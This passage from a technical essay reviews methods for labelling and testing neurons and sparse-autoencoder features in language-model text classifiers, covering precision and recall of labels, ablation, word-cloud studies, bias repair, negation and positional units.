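Twenty of the 25 neurons have a z-score of −3.7796, the lowest possible when comparing ten target sentences with ten non-target sentences. This score requires $U = 0$, which means every target sentence activated the neuron more strongly than every non-target sentence.

The percentages in the same table often rule this out. For neuron 18, 90% of the target sentences and 30% of the non-target ones exceeded the threshold, so one target sentence scored below three non-target sentences. At least three pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and the z-score can't be lower than −3.55. The same conflict affects 15 of the 20 neurons. It also affects neuron 60, whose z-score implies two wrong pairs while its percentages imply at least four.

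The p-values agree with the z-scores, so the mistake is more likely to be in the percentages, unless the two columns come from different sentences or activations. The main finding probably holds either way, since a z-score of −3.55 is still highly significant. But the exact figures for a particular neuron need checking against the public result files before anyone relies on them.

### Two ways for a label to fail

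Let $C$ be the set of inputs that a label covers and $N$ the set of inputs that activate the unit. Inputs in $C$ that don't activate the unit lower the label's precision, and inputs in $N$ that the label doesn't cover lower its recall.

The share of target sentences that activate a neuron estimates its precision. Estimating recall requires collecting inputs that activate the neuron and finding what share of them fit the label. The 2025 study didn't do this, although the positive sets would have made it easy. For example, one could count how many of the news items in neuron 1's positive set concern Iraq or Gaza.

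A neuron can respond to only a small share of non-target sentences and still activate mostly on text that doesn't fit its label. Suppose a label covers 50 of 1,000 news items, and the neuron responds to 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then activates on 45 items that fit the label and 95 that don't, so the label accounts for only about a third of its activations. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) makes this point about image classifiers and proposes giving each label an error margin that shows how likely an input that activates the neuron is to fit the label.

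Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both failures in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 with the best scores. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each label and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label.

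Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, even for these top-scoring labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not to "Thursday". Many labels were also too vague to test strictly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella.

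These errors did not show up in the original scores because of how the test texts were chosen. Each score compared real activations with those GPT-4 predicted from the label, using five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is labelled "years 2000 and 2001" but responds only to "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the test will almost never reveal the mistake. Across the 300 labels, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1.

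Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that this sampling scheme is weak. When half the texts were top examples, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units, though correlation otherwise passed this test. They also warn that tests using only generated text favour labels that are too narrow, since such text seldom covers everything a unit responds to. This is a reason to doubt "Iraq, Baghdad, Gaza Strip" in particular.

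*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction mathematically for sparse autoencoders. A unit *detects* a concept if it responds to all of the concept's examples ($C \subseteq N$), and *separates* it if it also responds to nothing else in the data ($C = N$). Searching for the unit that best fits a concept can therefore give a different answer from searching for the concept that best fits a unit. For example, a unit that responds to tigers and cars detects tigers, but "tigers" is a poor description of it because it leaves out the cars.

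In synthetic data, when a unit chosen for one concept also covered all of another, about 80% of the time its best label was a different concept from the one it was chosen for. The best single unit for a class may also fit it poorly. For one-star Yelp sentences, one feature reached an F1 of 0.541, and requiring three features to be active together raised this only to 0.590.

The same problem appeared in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, with its tokens' first letters as the concepts. The narrowest feature that responded to most tokens beginning with "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing the feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Even a test on new examples can make a label look more accurate than it is if the examples include too few near misses.

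SAEfarer, a tool presented by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, makes some of this checking easy to do by hand. A user types a sentence and sees whether it activates a chosen feature of a text classifier. In their example, a feature of a news classifier responds to sports statistics. To test that description, a user could try election statistics, then a match report without numbers. The tool also plots the feature's activation against the predicted probability of each class, but a correlation there doesn't show that the feature changes the prediction.

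### Switching a unit off

In the toy network, ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero and computing the class probabilities again. For "Phelps wins gold medal", this gives:

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units on | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Unit A off | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Unit B off | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Switching off unit A makes the network classify the headline as Business instead of Sports, while switching off unit B makes it slightly more confident in Sports. The Sports prediction therefore depends heavily on A, and B counts weakly against it.

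Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate neurons "which in turn influence the network's output", but they didn't test that influence. Switching off one unit at a time may not settle the question, because real networks have several units that do similar work. If the seven Iraq neurons are near copies of one another, switching off one might change almost nothing, while switching off all seven could make the network much worse at classifying World stories. Switching off all the units that share a label at once would show whether this happens.

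Averages can also hide an effect. If a unit is active in 1% of documents and switching it off changes the prediction for half of those, only 0.5% of all predictions change. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) points out that averaging over a whole dataset undervalues such units. It is better to also report the effect on just the documents that activate the unit.

Huang and colleagues used a more specific intervention than switching neurons off. They gave the model "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now output "2001". They tried this with increasingly large groups of neurons on tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen for their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, though numbers were a partial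 exception.

Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. This is mildly encouraging for word counts, which stay closer to the activations than written labels do. But the groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

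### Do readable filters matter more?

In their 2020 FIND study, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people can tell from word clouds which units a classifier needs. Their convolutional networks had 30 filters, ten each for runs of two, three and four words. Each filter's cloud showed the n-grams that max-pooling selected, with larger type for higher activations. Ten crowd workers judged each cloud.

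To switch filters off, they added a table $\mathbf{Q}$ of ones and zeros to the final layer. With $\mathbf{f}$ for the 30 activations and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the class probabilities become

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Setting a column of $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero disconnects one filter from every class. They then retrained $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ on the original training data and left the filters unchanged.

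The retraining changes what the experiment measures. Ablation alone shows how much the trained classifier relied on a filter, whereas ablation followed by retraining shows how well the remaining filters can replace it. The second measurement is more useful for repairing a classifier, but it can understate a filter's role when the goal is to explain the original classifier.

The ranking experiment used deliberately small training sets, so that some filters would be good and others poor. One task was to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews after training on 500 examples, and the other was to sort Amazon reviews into four product categories after training on 100. For Yelp, workers chose one of five answers, from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative". Each answer gave the filter a score between −2 and 2, positive if the answer matched the class the filter's weights supported and negative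 if it contradicted that class. For Amazon, the score depended on the filter's weight for the category the worker chose.

The researchers averaged each filter's ten scores and sorted the filters into three ranks of ten, with A the best and C the worst. One rank C filter had an average of −0.7 because some workers read its cloud as praise, while the network used the filter as evidence of a negative review. The table gives the F1 scores after switching off each rank, averaged over three networks. The last two columns give the results of the same experiment with recurrent networks, which also had 30 units.

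| Ranks off | Yelp, convolutional | Products, convolutional | Yelp, recurrent | Products, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

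For the convolutional networks, removing rank A hurts most and removing rank C hurts least on both tasks, as one would hope. The small gain on Yelp from removing rank C is much less certain than this order, since the scores of the three networks typically differed by about 0.04. The study also doesn't compare these results with removing ten random filters, or the ten with the largest weights. It shows that the workers' judgements carry information about which filters are important, but a program might have found the same filters without word clouds.

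The results for recurrent networks are much weaker. On Yelp, switching off the rank A units made almost no difference, and switching off the rank B units hurt performance more. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds described these units badly. Each unit had two clouds, one made from the three words with the most positive relevance in each text and the other from the three with the most negative. These clouds show little about how a recurrent unit combines words.

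They also note that the units seem redundant, since switching off 20 of the 30 never lowered the score on Yelp by more than 0.036. This makes the result hard to interpret, because if the remaining units can replace almost any others after retraining, even perfect word clouds wouldn't predict the drops in score. Repeating the ablations without retraining would help to show whether the result comes from redundancy or from flaws in the word clouds.

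### Repairing biased classifiers

The next experiments used the workers' answers to repair classifiers. A filter went off if the majority didn't choose the class that its weights supported. To measure gender bias, the researchers compared the overall false positive rate with the rate for texts that mention men and the rate for texts that mention women, and added the two differences:

$$\text{false positive gap} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\, \text{female}\}} |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t|$$

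The false negative gap works the same way. When the network classifies people as surgeons or nurses, a false positive is a surgeon it labels a nurse. If this happened to 5% of surgeons overall, 2% of the men and 20% of the women, the false positive gap would be 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18.

| Task and who chose | Filters off | False positive gap | False negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
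| Occupations, workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Occupations, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the occupation task, switching off the filters the workers rejected reduced both gaps substantially, with little loss of accuracy. But the workers kept filters for phrases that mix gendered and job-related words, such as "she supervises nursing students". A single annotator then went through the word clouds again and switched off every filter whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced the gaps further, with almost no additional loss of accuracy.

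On abusive language, following the workers' judgments increased the bias. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers correctly judged these phrases abusive, so the filters stayed on. After 12 other filters were switched off, the retrained final layer probably relied more on these mixed ones. Following the stricter annotator's judgments reduced both gaps below their original values, but required switching off 18 filters and lowered F1 by four points.

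The workers read the word clouds correctly, but they had judged whether the words belonged to the class, while the repair depended on whether the filter also responded to gender. Even knowing that a filter responds to gender leaves an awkward choice, because ablating it also removes its useful part. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for any filter that detects several patterns.

The religion task had a cleaner result, because switching off filters for people's names removes nothing relevant. The networks did slightly worse on the original newsgroups but better on the new web pages, where F1 for atheism rose by about 15 points. The workers knew that a name like "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism outside those newsgroups, which the networks couldn't have learned from the training data.

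Switching filters off helped less when the dataset had fewer such accidental patterns. In a sentiment classifier for clothing reviews, workers switched off six filters, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews. F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. In its method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features that influence a classifier and switches off the irrelevant ones. The test task was again predicting occupations from biographies. Some features responded to medical or academic terms, and others to "he" or to female names. Nobody could run the same procedure on individual neurons because they were too hard to interpret.

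*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later replaced human judgement with a search over the features that contribute most to gender predictions, and *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. A successful automatic repair shows that the features separate gender from occupation, but it no longer tests whether people can understand them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returns to picking out gender features by hand. It also runs the classifier with and without retraining, a comparison that FIND lacked.

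### Logical formulas and edited sentences

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for descriptions more precise than a list of words. They studied a classifier for *natural language inference*. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, it decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They started with the 1,024 neurons just before the output and kept those active in at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs.

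The building blocks of a description were statements such as "the hypothesis contains 'sitting'" or "the premise contains a noun". They covered the 2,000 most common words and every part of speech, along with four levels of overlap between the two sentences. A search combined these with AND, OR and NOT, and could also replace a word by its five nearest neighbours in meaning. At each step it kept the ten formulas with the highest intersection over union:

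$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|C \cup N|}$$

This score falls when a formula covers pairs that don't activate the neuron and when it misses pairs that do. One neuron's formula was roughly "the hypothesis contains 'eating', 'sitting', 'sleeping' or 'sits', and the premise doesn't contain 'sits'". When this neuron activates, it makes the model more likely to predict contradiction. This is a shortcut based on how the dataset was written, since people who wrote contradictory hypotheses often had someone sit or sleep instead of doing what the premise described.

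The formula's IoU was 0.239. If it covers as many pairs as activate the neuron, only about 39% of the pairs in each set are also in the other, which leaves much of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. A higher score can be even less informative. Another neuron reached 0.586 with a formula that requires little more than a noun in the premise and the absence of a few words from the hypothesis. Nearly every pair satisfies that formula, so the score mostly reflects how often the neuron is active, and Mu and Andreas call the neuron's role unclear.

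Later work addressed two limits of the method, mainly for images. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and searched for separate formulas for different activation ranges. This limit matters less for the inference classifier, where any activation above zero counted. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the original search can miss the best formula and replaces it with a search that is guaranteed to find it.

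Mu and Andreas also asked whether neurons with good descriptions help the classifier. For each neuron, they measured the classifier's accuracy on the pairs that activated it. The correlation between this accuracy and IoU was −0.60, so the classifier tended to do worse when a neuron with a good description was active. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.31.

Their explanation is that inference needs more than spotting words, so a neuron that a short formula describes well is probably a shortcut. In images, the available concepts were objects that do help identify a scene. I would trust the correlation more if it accounted for how often each neuron is active, which affects IoU. Still, it is a useful warning against treating readable units as a sign of a good classifier.

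Finally, the researchers used the formulas to write sentences that the classifier would get wrong. One neuron responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis and supports contradiction. The classifier correctly answered that the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the classifier answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women around a table had the same effect, as expected from another neuron's formula.

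These edits show that the formulas can predict mistakes, which most word lists have not done, but they don't establish that the neurons in question cause those mistakes. "Nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction throughout the dataset, so many neurons may respond to it, and changing the sentence changes the input to all of them. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their explanations as causal proof.

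Combining an edit with an intervention would show whether the word "nobody" acts through the "nobody" neuron. One could run the classifier on "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" while holding that neuron at its activation for the original hypothesis. If the classifier no longer answered "contradiction", it does. If the classifier still answered "contradiction", other neurons would be enough to produce the mistake, however well the formula describes this one.

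## What word lists miss about context and word order

In a hypothetical classifier of film reviews, two units respond to "good". Unit P responds whenever the word appears, while unit Q responds only if no negation comes earlier in the sentence.

| Sentence | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| A good film | 1 | 1 |
| The cast is good | 1 | 1 |
| Not a good film | 1 | 0 |
| The songs were never good | 1 | 0 |

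Both units' word lists contain only "good", because no other word raises either unit's activation. Yet Q's activation is much better evidence of a positive review.

The counts only faintly distinguish P from Q. If 80 of 1,000 occurrences of "good" follow a negation, P responds to all 1,000 and Q to 920. Anyone who saw a response rate of 0.92 would probably attribute the missing 8% to noise. The bottom of Q's ranking gives a better clue. Deleting "not" from "Not a good film" raises Q's activation from 0 to 1, so the removal rule gives "not" a credit of −1. But a summary made only from text that activates Q leaves out that sentence.

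A word list can lose word order completely. The reviews "not good but funny" and "good but not funny" contain the same four words. Suppose one unit responds when "not" comes before "good", and another when "good" comes before "not". Each responds to one of the reviews, and deleting either "not" or "good" stops it from responding. Both units' lists therefore give "not" and "good" equal credit, and correcting for base rates can't distinguish the lists. Listing whole phrases helps when the words are close together, as in Jacovi and colleagues' filters, but a three-word phrase can't include a negation eight words earlier.

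### Negation in language models

Real networks have units that depend on negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, compared pairs of sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They measured activations at "finish", which appears in both. In each of three language models, they found a sparse autoencoder feature that responded selectively to negated sentences. Adding or subtracting this one feature was enough to insert or remove a negation in the model's translations across several languages. A list of the words at which such a feature activates could consist of verbs like "finish" and never include "not".

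*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces how "not" affects the representation of a later word, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attention first carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated phrase, which promotes answers such as "mammal". The researchers found evidence of this in more than 80% of their examples. The same layers also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly. An activation at "amphibian" can therefore represent "not an amphibian", although a word list would show only "amphibian".

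But some parts of these models behave as if "not" were missing. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Attention in the later layers caused part of this gap. It promoted words associated with a concept, such as "frog", whether or not the prompt negated that concept, so a word list would describe these late components fairly well. Disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

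### Neurons that track position

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTM translation models and found some neurons that word lists describe well and others that they don't. They trained a linear classifier to predict a linguistic property from the activations, then picked the neurons with the largest weights. For some of these neurons, they listed the ten words that activated each one most.

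Three of the lists are easy to read. Nine of the ten words for one neuron are months, and the exception is "presidential". A second neuron's list starts with "no", "not" and "nothing", though it ends with "whether" and "appeal". The third list contains only two-digit numbers. The negation list is useful, but it shows only that the neuron detects negating words, not which part of the sentence they negate.

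Neuron 1903 responds to a word's position in the sentence, whatever the word is. Its activation is strongly negative at the start, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Dalvi and colleagues found it by training their linear classifier to predict whether a word was near the beginning, middle or end. Its word list would be misleading, like those of the OPT neurons that respond only at the first few positions of a text. The list would probably consist of full stops and the words that tend to end sentences in the corpus.

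Several position neurons also ranked among the most important in the network. Dalvi and colleagues trained several networks on different data and ranked each neuron's importance by how closely its activations matched those of some neuron in another network. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a standard score based on overlap with human translations. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only half a point. The top group also included neurons for conjunctions and punctuation, so position doesn't account for the whole drop. Translation depends on word order much more than sorting news by topic does, so position neurons may matter less in a topic classifier.

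A simple statistic can catch such units before anyone reads their lists. Voita and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between a neuron's response and the position in the text:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is its overall response rate, and $T$ is the length of the texts, which was 2,048 tokens in the study by Voita and colleagues. The result is 0 if position makes no difference and 0.69 if the neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if the value exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second just exceeds this threshold, so the test also includes neurons that depend only partly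 on position.

In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten positional neurons each responded only within certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole text. The larger models encoded position less explicitly.

### How many units come down to words

Estimates of how many units in a modern language model can be explained by single words vary enormously, largely because the tests differ. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, used a generous test. They took a published sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and gave the model one token at a time, preceded only by a marker for the start of the text. Of the autoencoder's features, 76% responded to at least one token. Even when they tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, a minority of features responded to none of them. Dooms and Wilhelm don't give the size of this minority, but they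 describe its behaviour as semantically more interesting.

A feature can respond to an isolated token and still depend on context in ordinary text, so word lists don't necessarily describe all of the 76% of features that respond to isolated tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm used the isolated responses to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Among the 76%, they got the top token right for 39% and at least one token right for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of all features.

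They also labelled the first 21 features by hand. Thirteen respond to a single token, such as "told", or to a few related ones, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Others depend on the previous token. One responds to whatever follows "sorry" or "apologize", so its list would contain the words that come next but not "sorry" or "apologize" themselves. Another responds to the "s" in expressions like "20s", so its list would presumably contain only "s".

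Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a much stricter test to autoencoders from the same series. At least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations had to come from one word and its variants, the second-highest activation had to be at least 30% lower than the highest, and the token had to be a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed, which they report as 1.48%.

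That percentage compares features from all 12 layers with the width of one layer. The same features make up about 0.12% of all 294,912. The rule about the gap also seems too strict. If the 20 activations can include repeated occurrences of a word, as the 60% rule implies, a feature that responded equally strongly to "title" every time would have no gap and would fail. Dropping the complete-word rule and loosening the other two raised the count to 7,171, or 2.4% of all features.

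About 91% of the 364 features were in the first layer, before the model has mixed much information between words. Dooms and Wilhelm studied a much later layer, where Cho and colleagues' test finds almost nothing. So most of the features that a single word describes well are in the early layers, while many later features respond to isolated words but not only to them.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined features using only the model's weights, without running any text through it. For each feature, they found the ten tokens it promotes most and checked whether these were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed.

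The figure of a quarter depends heavily on Liu and Deng's thresholds. They set each one at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by design. The dividing line is still reasonable, because an independent language model's judgments of which features had coherent tokens mostly matched theirs. The pattern across layers is more robust, with the share high in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end.

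The number of word-like features also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that common words and short phrases dominate the training data, so the autoencoder uses many of its features to reproduce them. They add a separate table with one fixed vector for each token. The table reconstructs the part of the activation that the token determines, so the features can represent context instead.

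With this change, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76%, which came from a different autoencoder and apparently a looser threshold. One of the new features detects commas inside parentheses and another detects the colon between hours and minutes, but their word lists would each contain only a punctuation mark. A third responds to any token that has already appeared in the text, so its list would look like a random collection of words.

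### When the word list beats the label

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing complex meaning in a unit that only detects words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that responded more to step-by-step reasoning than to ordinary text. Earlier researchers had called such features "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's top tokens into ordinary web text to see whether the feature would respond.

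Between 45% and 90% of the features responded measurably more, some only weakly, depending on the model, layer and dataset. In the 14 main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the features fell into the strongest category. A list such as "wait", "but" and "let" would describe these features better than "reasoning".

The remaining features needed more context. Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples to the claim that 248 of them detected reasoning, and it found some for every one. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down", which a word list would miss. But they also responded to these phrases in text that contained no reasoning, and stopped responding when the same reasoning was paraphrased, so labeling them "reasoning" would overstate what they detect.

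### Snippets and errors in place of counts

Newer tools for text classifiers show the text around the words that activate a feature. Kerrigan and colleagues' 2026 paper on SAEfarer analyses a BERT classifier for AG News using a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features, eight of them active for each token. For each feature, the tool displays the strongest activations as *snippets*, which include a few words on either side of the token that activated the feature. A coloured line under each word shows how strongly the feature responded there.

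One feature responds to the first number in a sports score. Its word list would contain only numerals, but the text snippets that activate it make the pattern obvious. Snippets also help distinguish word senses. Another feature's strongest activations are all about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones include a passage about someone who was "shuttled" away from neglect. A word list would show "shuttle" and "shuttled", which look like two forms of the same word.

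Snippets can still be too short to show what a word refers to. The same feature responds weakly to "enterprise" in a story that compares something to the USS Enterprise. Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, but the story is labelled Sci/Tech, so it could equally be the starship from *Star Trek*.

SAEfarer also calculates a *confusion matrix* for each feature, a table of predicted classes against true classes for only the documents that activate the feature. A user can rank the features by a particular error, such as Sci/Tech stories that the model classifies as Business, and then read snippets for the top-ranked features. A word list doesn't let the user start from an error and look for the units involved in a comparable way.

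The matrix also has a weakness, because it counts a document even if only one token activates the feature slightly. With eight features per token, an average AG News item of about 40 words could activate more than 300 features. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are noisier and suggest giving strong ones more weight.

They tried the tool with five doctoral students who work on interpretability. After some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier. On a standard usability questionnaire, the tool averaged 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". The students liked the rankings by error, but several of their complaints were about missing context:

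- They often wanted to read the whole document. For some features with high error rates, they couldn't tell from the snippet whether the model was wrong or the news item had the wrong label.
- Copying a snippet into the tool's test box sometimes produced different activations, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original ones.
- Most wanted to see every feature that responded to a given text, instead of one feature at a time.
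- Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that usually activate them.

The second complaint shows that even the snippet can leave out part of the cause. The last one is in effect a request for word lists to use as an index. The study suggests that people want both words and documents, but five specialists are too few to show how well practitioners in general would do, and the study didn't compare SAEfarer with a tool based on word counts.

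### One set of features per document

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* introduces ClassifSAE, which gives its autoencoder one vector per document rather than one per word. The vector comes from the position where the model gathers the information for its prediction. A small classifier, trained at the same time, encourages the autoencoder to put the relevant information in about 20 features. A penalty discourages any feature from responding to more than a tenth of the documents. On AG News, the features included one for technology companies and one for cybersecurity and spam.

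The experiments used seven language models, with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, on AG News, film reviews and two sets of tweets. Replacing the original vector with one rebuilt from the 20 features left 96% to 98% of predictions unchanged, depending on the model. Switching off one feature changed the prediction for 10% to 18% of the documents that activated it. A rival method, HI-Concept, had larger effects with six of the seven models, but its features were much less specific, as they were active in 39% to 62% of all documents.

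The study measured a feature's coherence by using a separate network to calculate how similar the documents that activate it are to one another. ClassifSAE scored highest with six models. The paper reports that it scored highest in every case, but on Llama 3.1 8B another method had a slightly higher average, at 0.39 against 0.37. The measure may also miss differences in context and word order. If the separate network rates "a good film" and "not a good film" as similar, a feature that doesn't distinguish them can still score well.

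Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 models with word counts. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. They trained a linear classifier on these binary values to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. The classifier reached F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat one based on TF-IDF word counts.

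Adding up activations ignores the order of the tokens, as counting words does, but each feature's activation depends on the preceding text, so some information about order survives. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from this, because the features also reflect what Gemma learned about related words during training, which a word count lacks. The middle layers worked slightly better than the early and late ones. Liu and Deng found fewer features tied to particular words in the middle layers of the same Gemma 2 models, so the best layers for classification may be the hardest to summarize with word lists.

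### Where a word list is enough

The extra context adds little for a unit that responds to vocabulary. One SAEfarer feature responds to mentions of two Nintendo game systems, the Wii and the DS, and another to discussion of hostages. A short word list would describe either feature. Topic classification depends on many units of this kind, because words like "coach" and "shares" usually indicate the topic whatever their order. Even "not" makes little difference, since a story about a team that did not win is still about sport.

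Dalvi and colleagues found that their networks represented months with just a couple of neurons but spread nouns, verbs and places over many more. This suggests that a word list is most informative when one or two units represent a small, fixed set of words.

A researcher can also make word lists for every unit in a single pass through the corpus and scan thirty of them in a few minutes. Reading twenty snippets for each of 6,144 features would mean reading more than 120,000 snippets, so it makes sense to start with the lists and read snippets only for units that have an odd list or a large effect on the predictions.

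Two quick tests can show which units need that closer look. Ma and colleagues' insertion test adds a unit's top words to unrelated documents. If the unit stays inactive, the words alone aren't enough to activate it. The second test shuffles the words of documents that activate the unit. Unit P at the start of this section would respond to "good" in any order, but unit Q would stop responding to "a good film, not long" whenever the shuffle put "not" before "good". Shuffled text is unlike the training data, so a drop in activation may have other causes, but a unit that responds just as strongly after many shuffles probably doesn't depend on word order.
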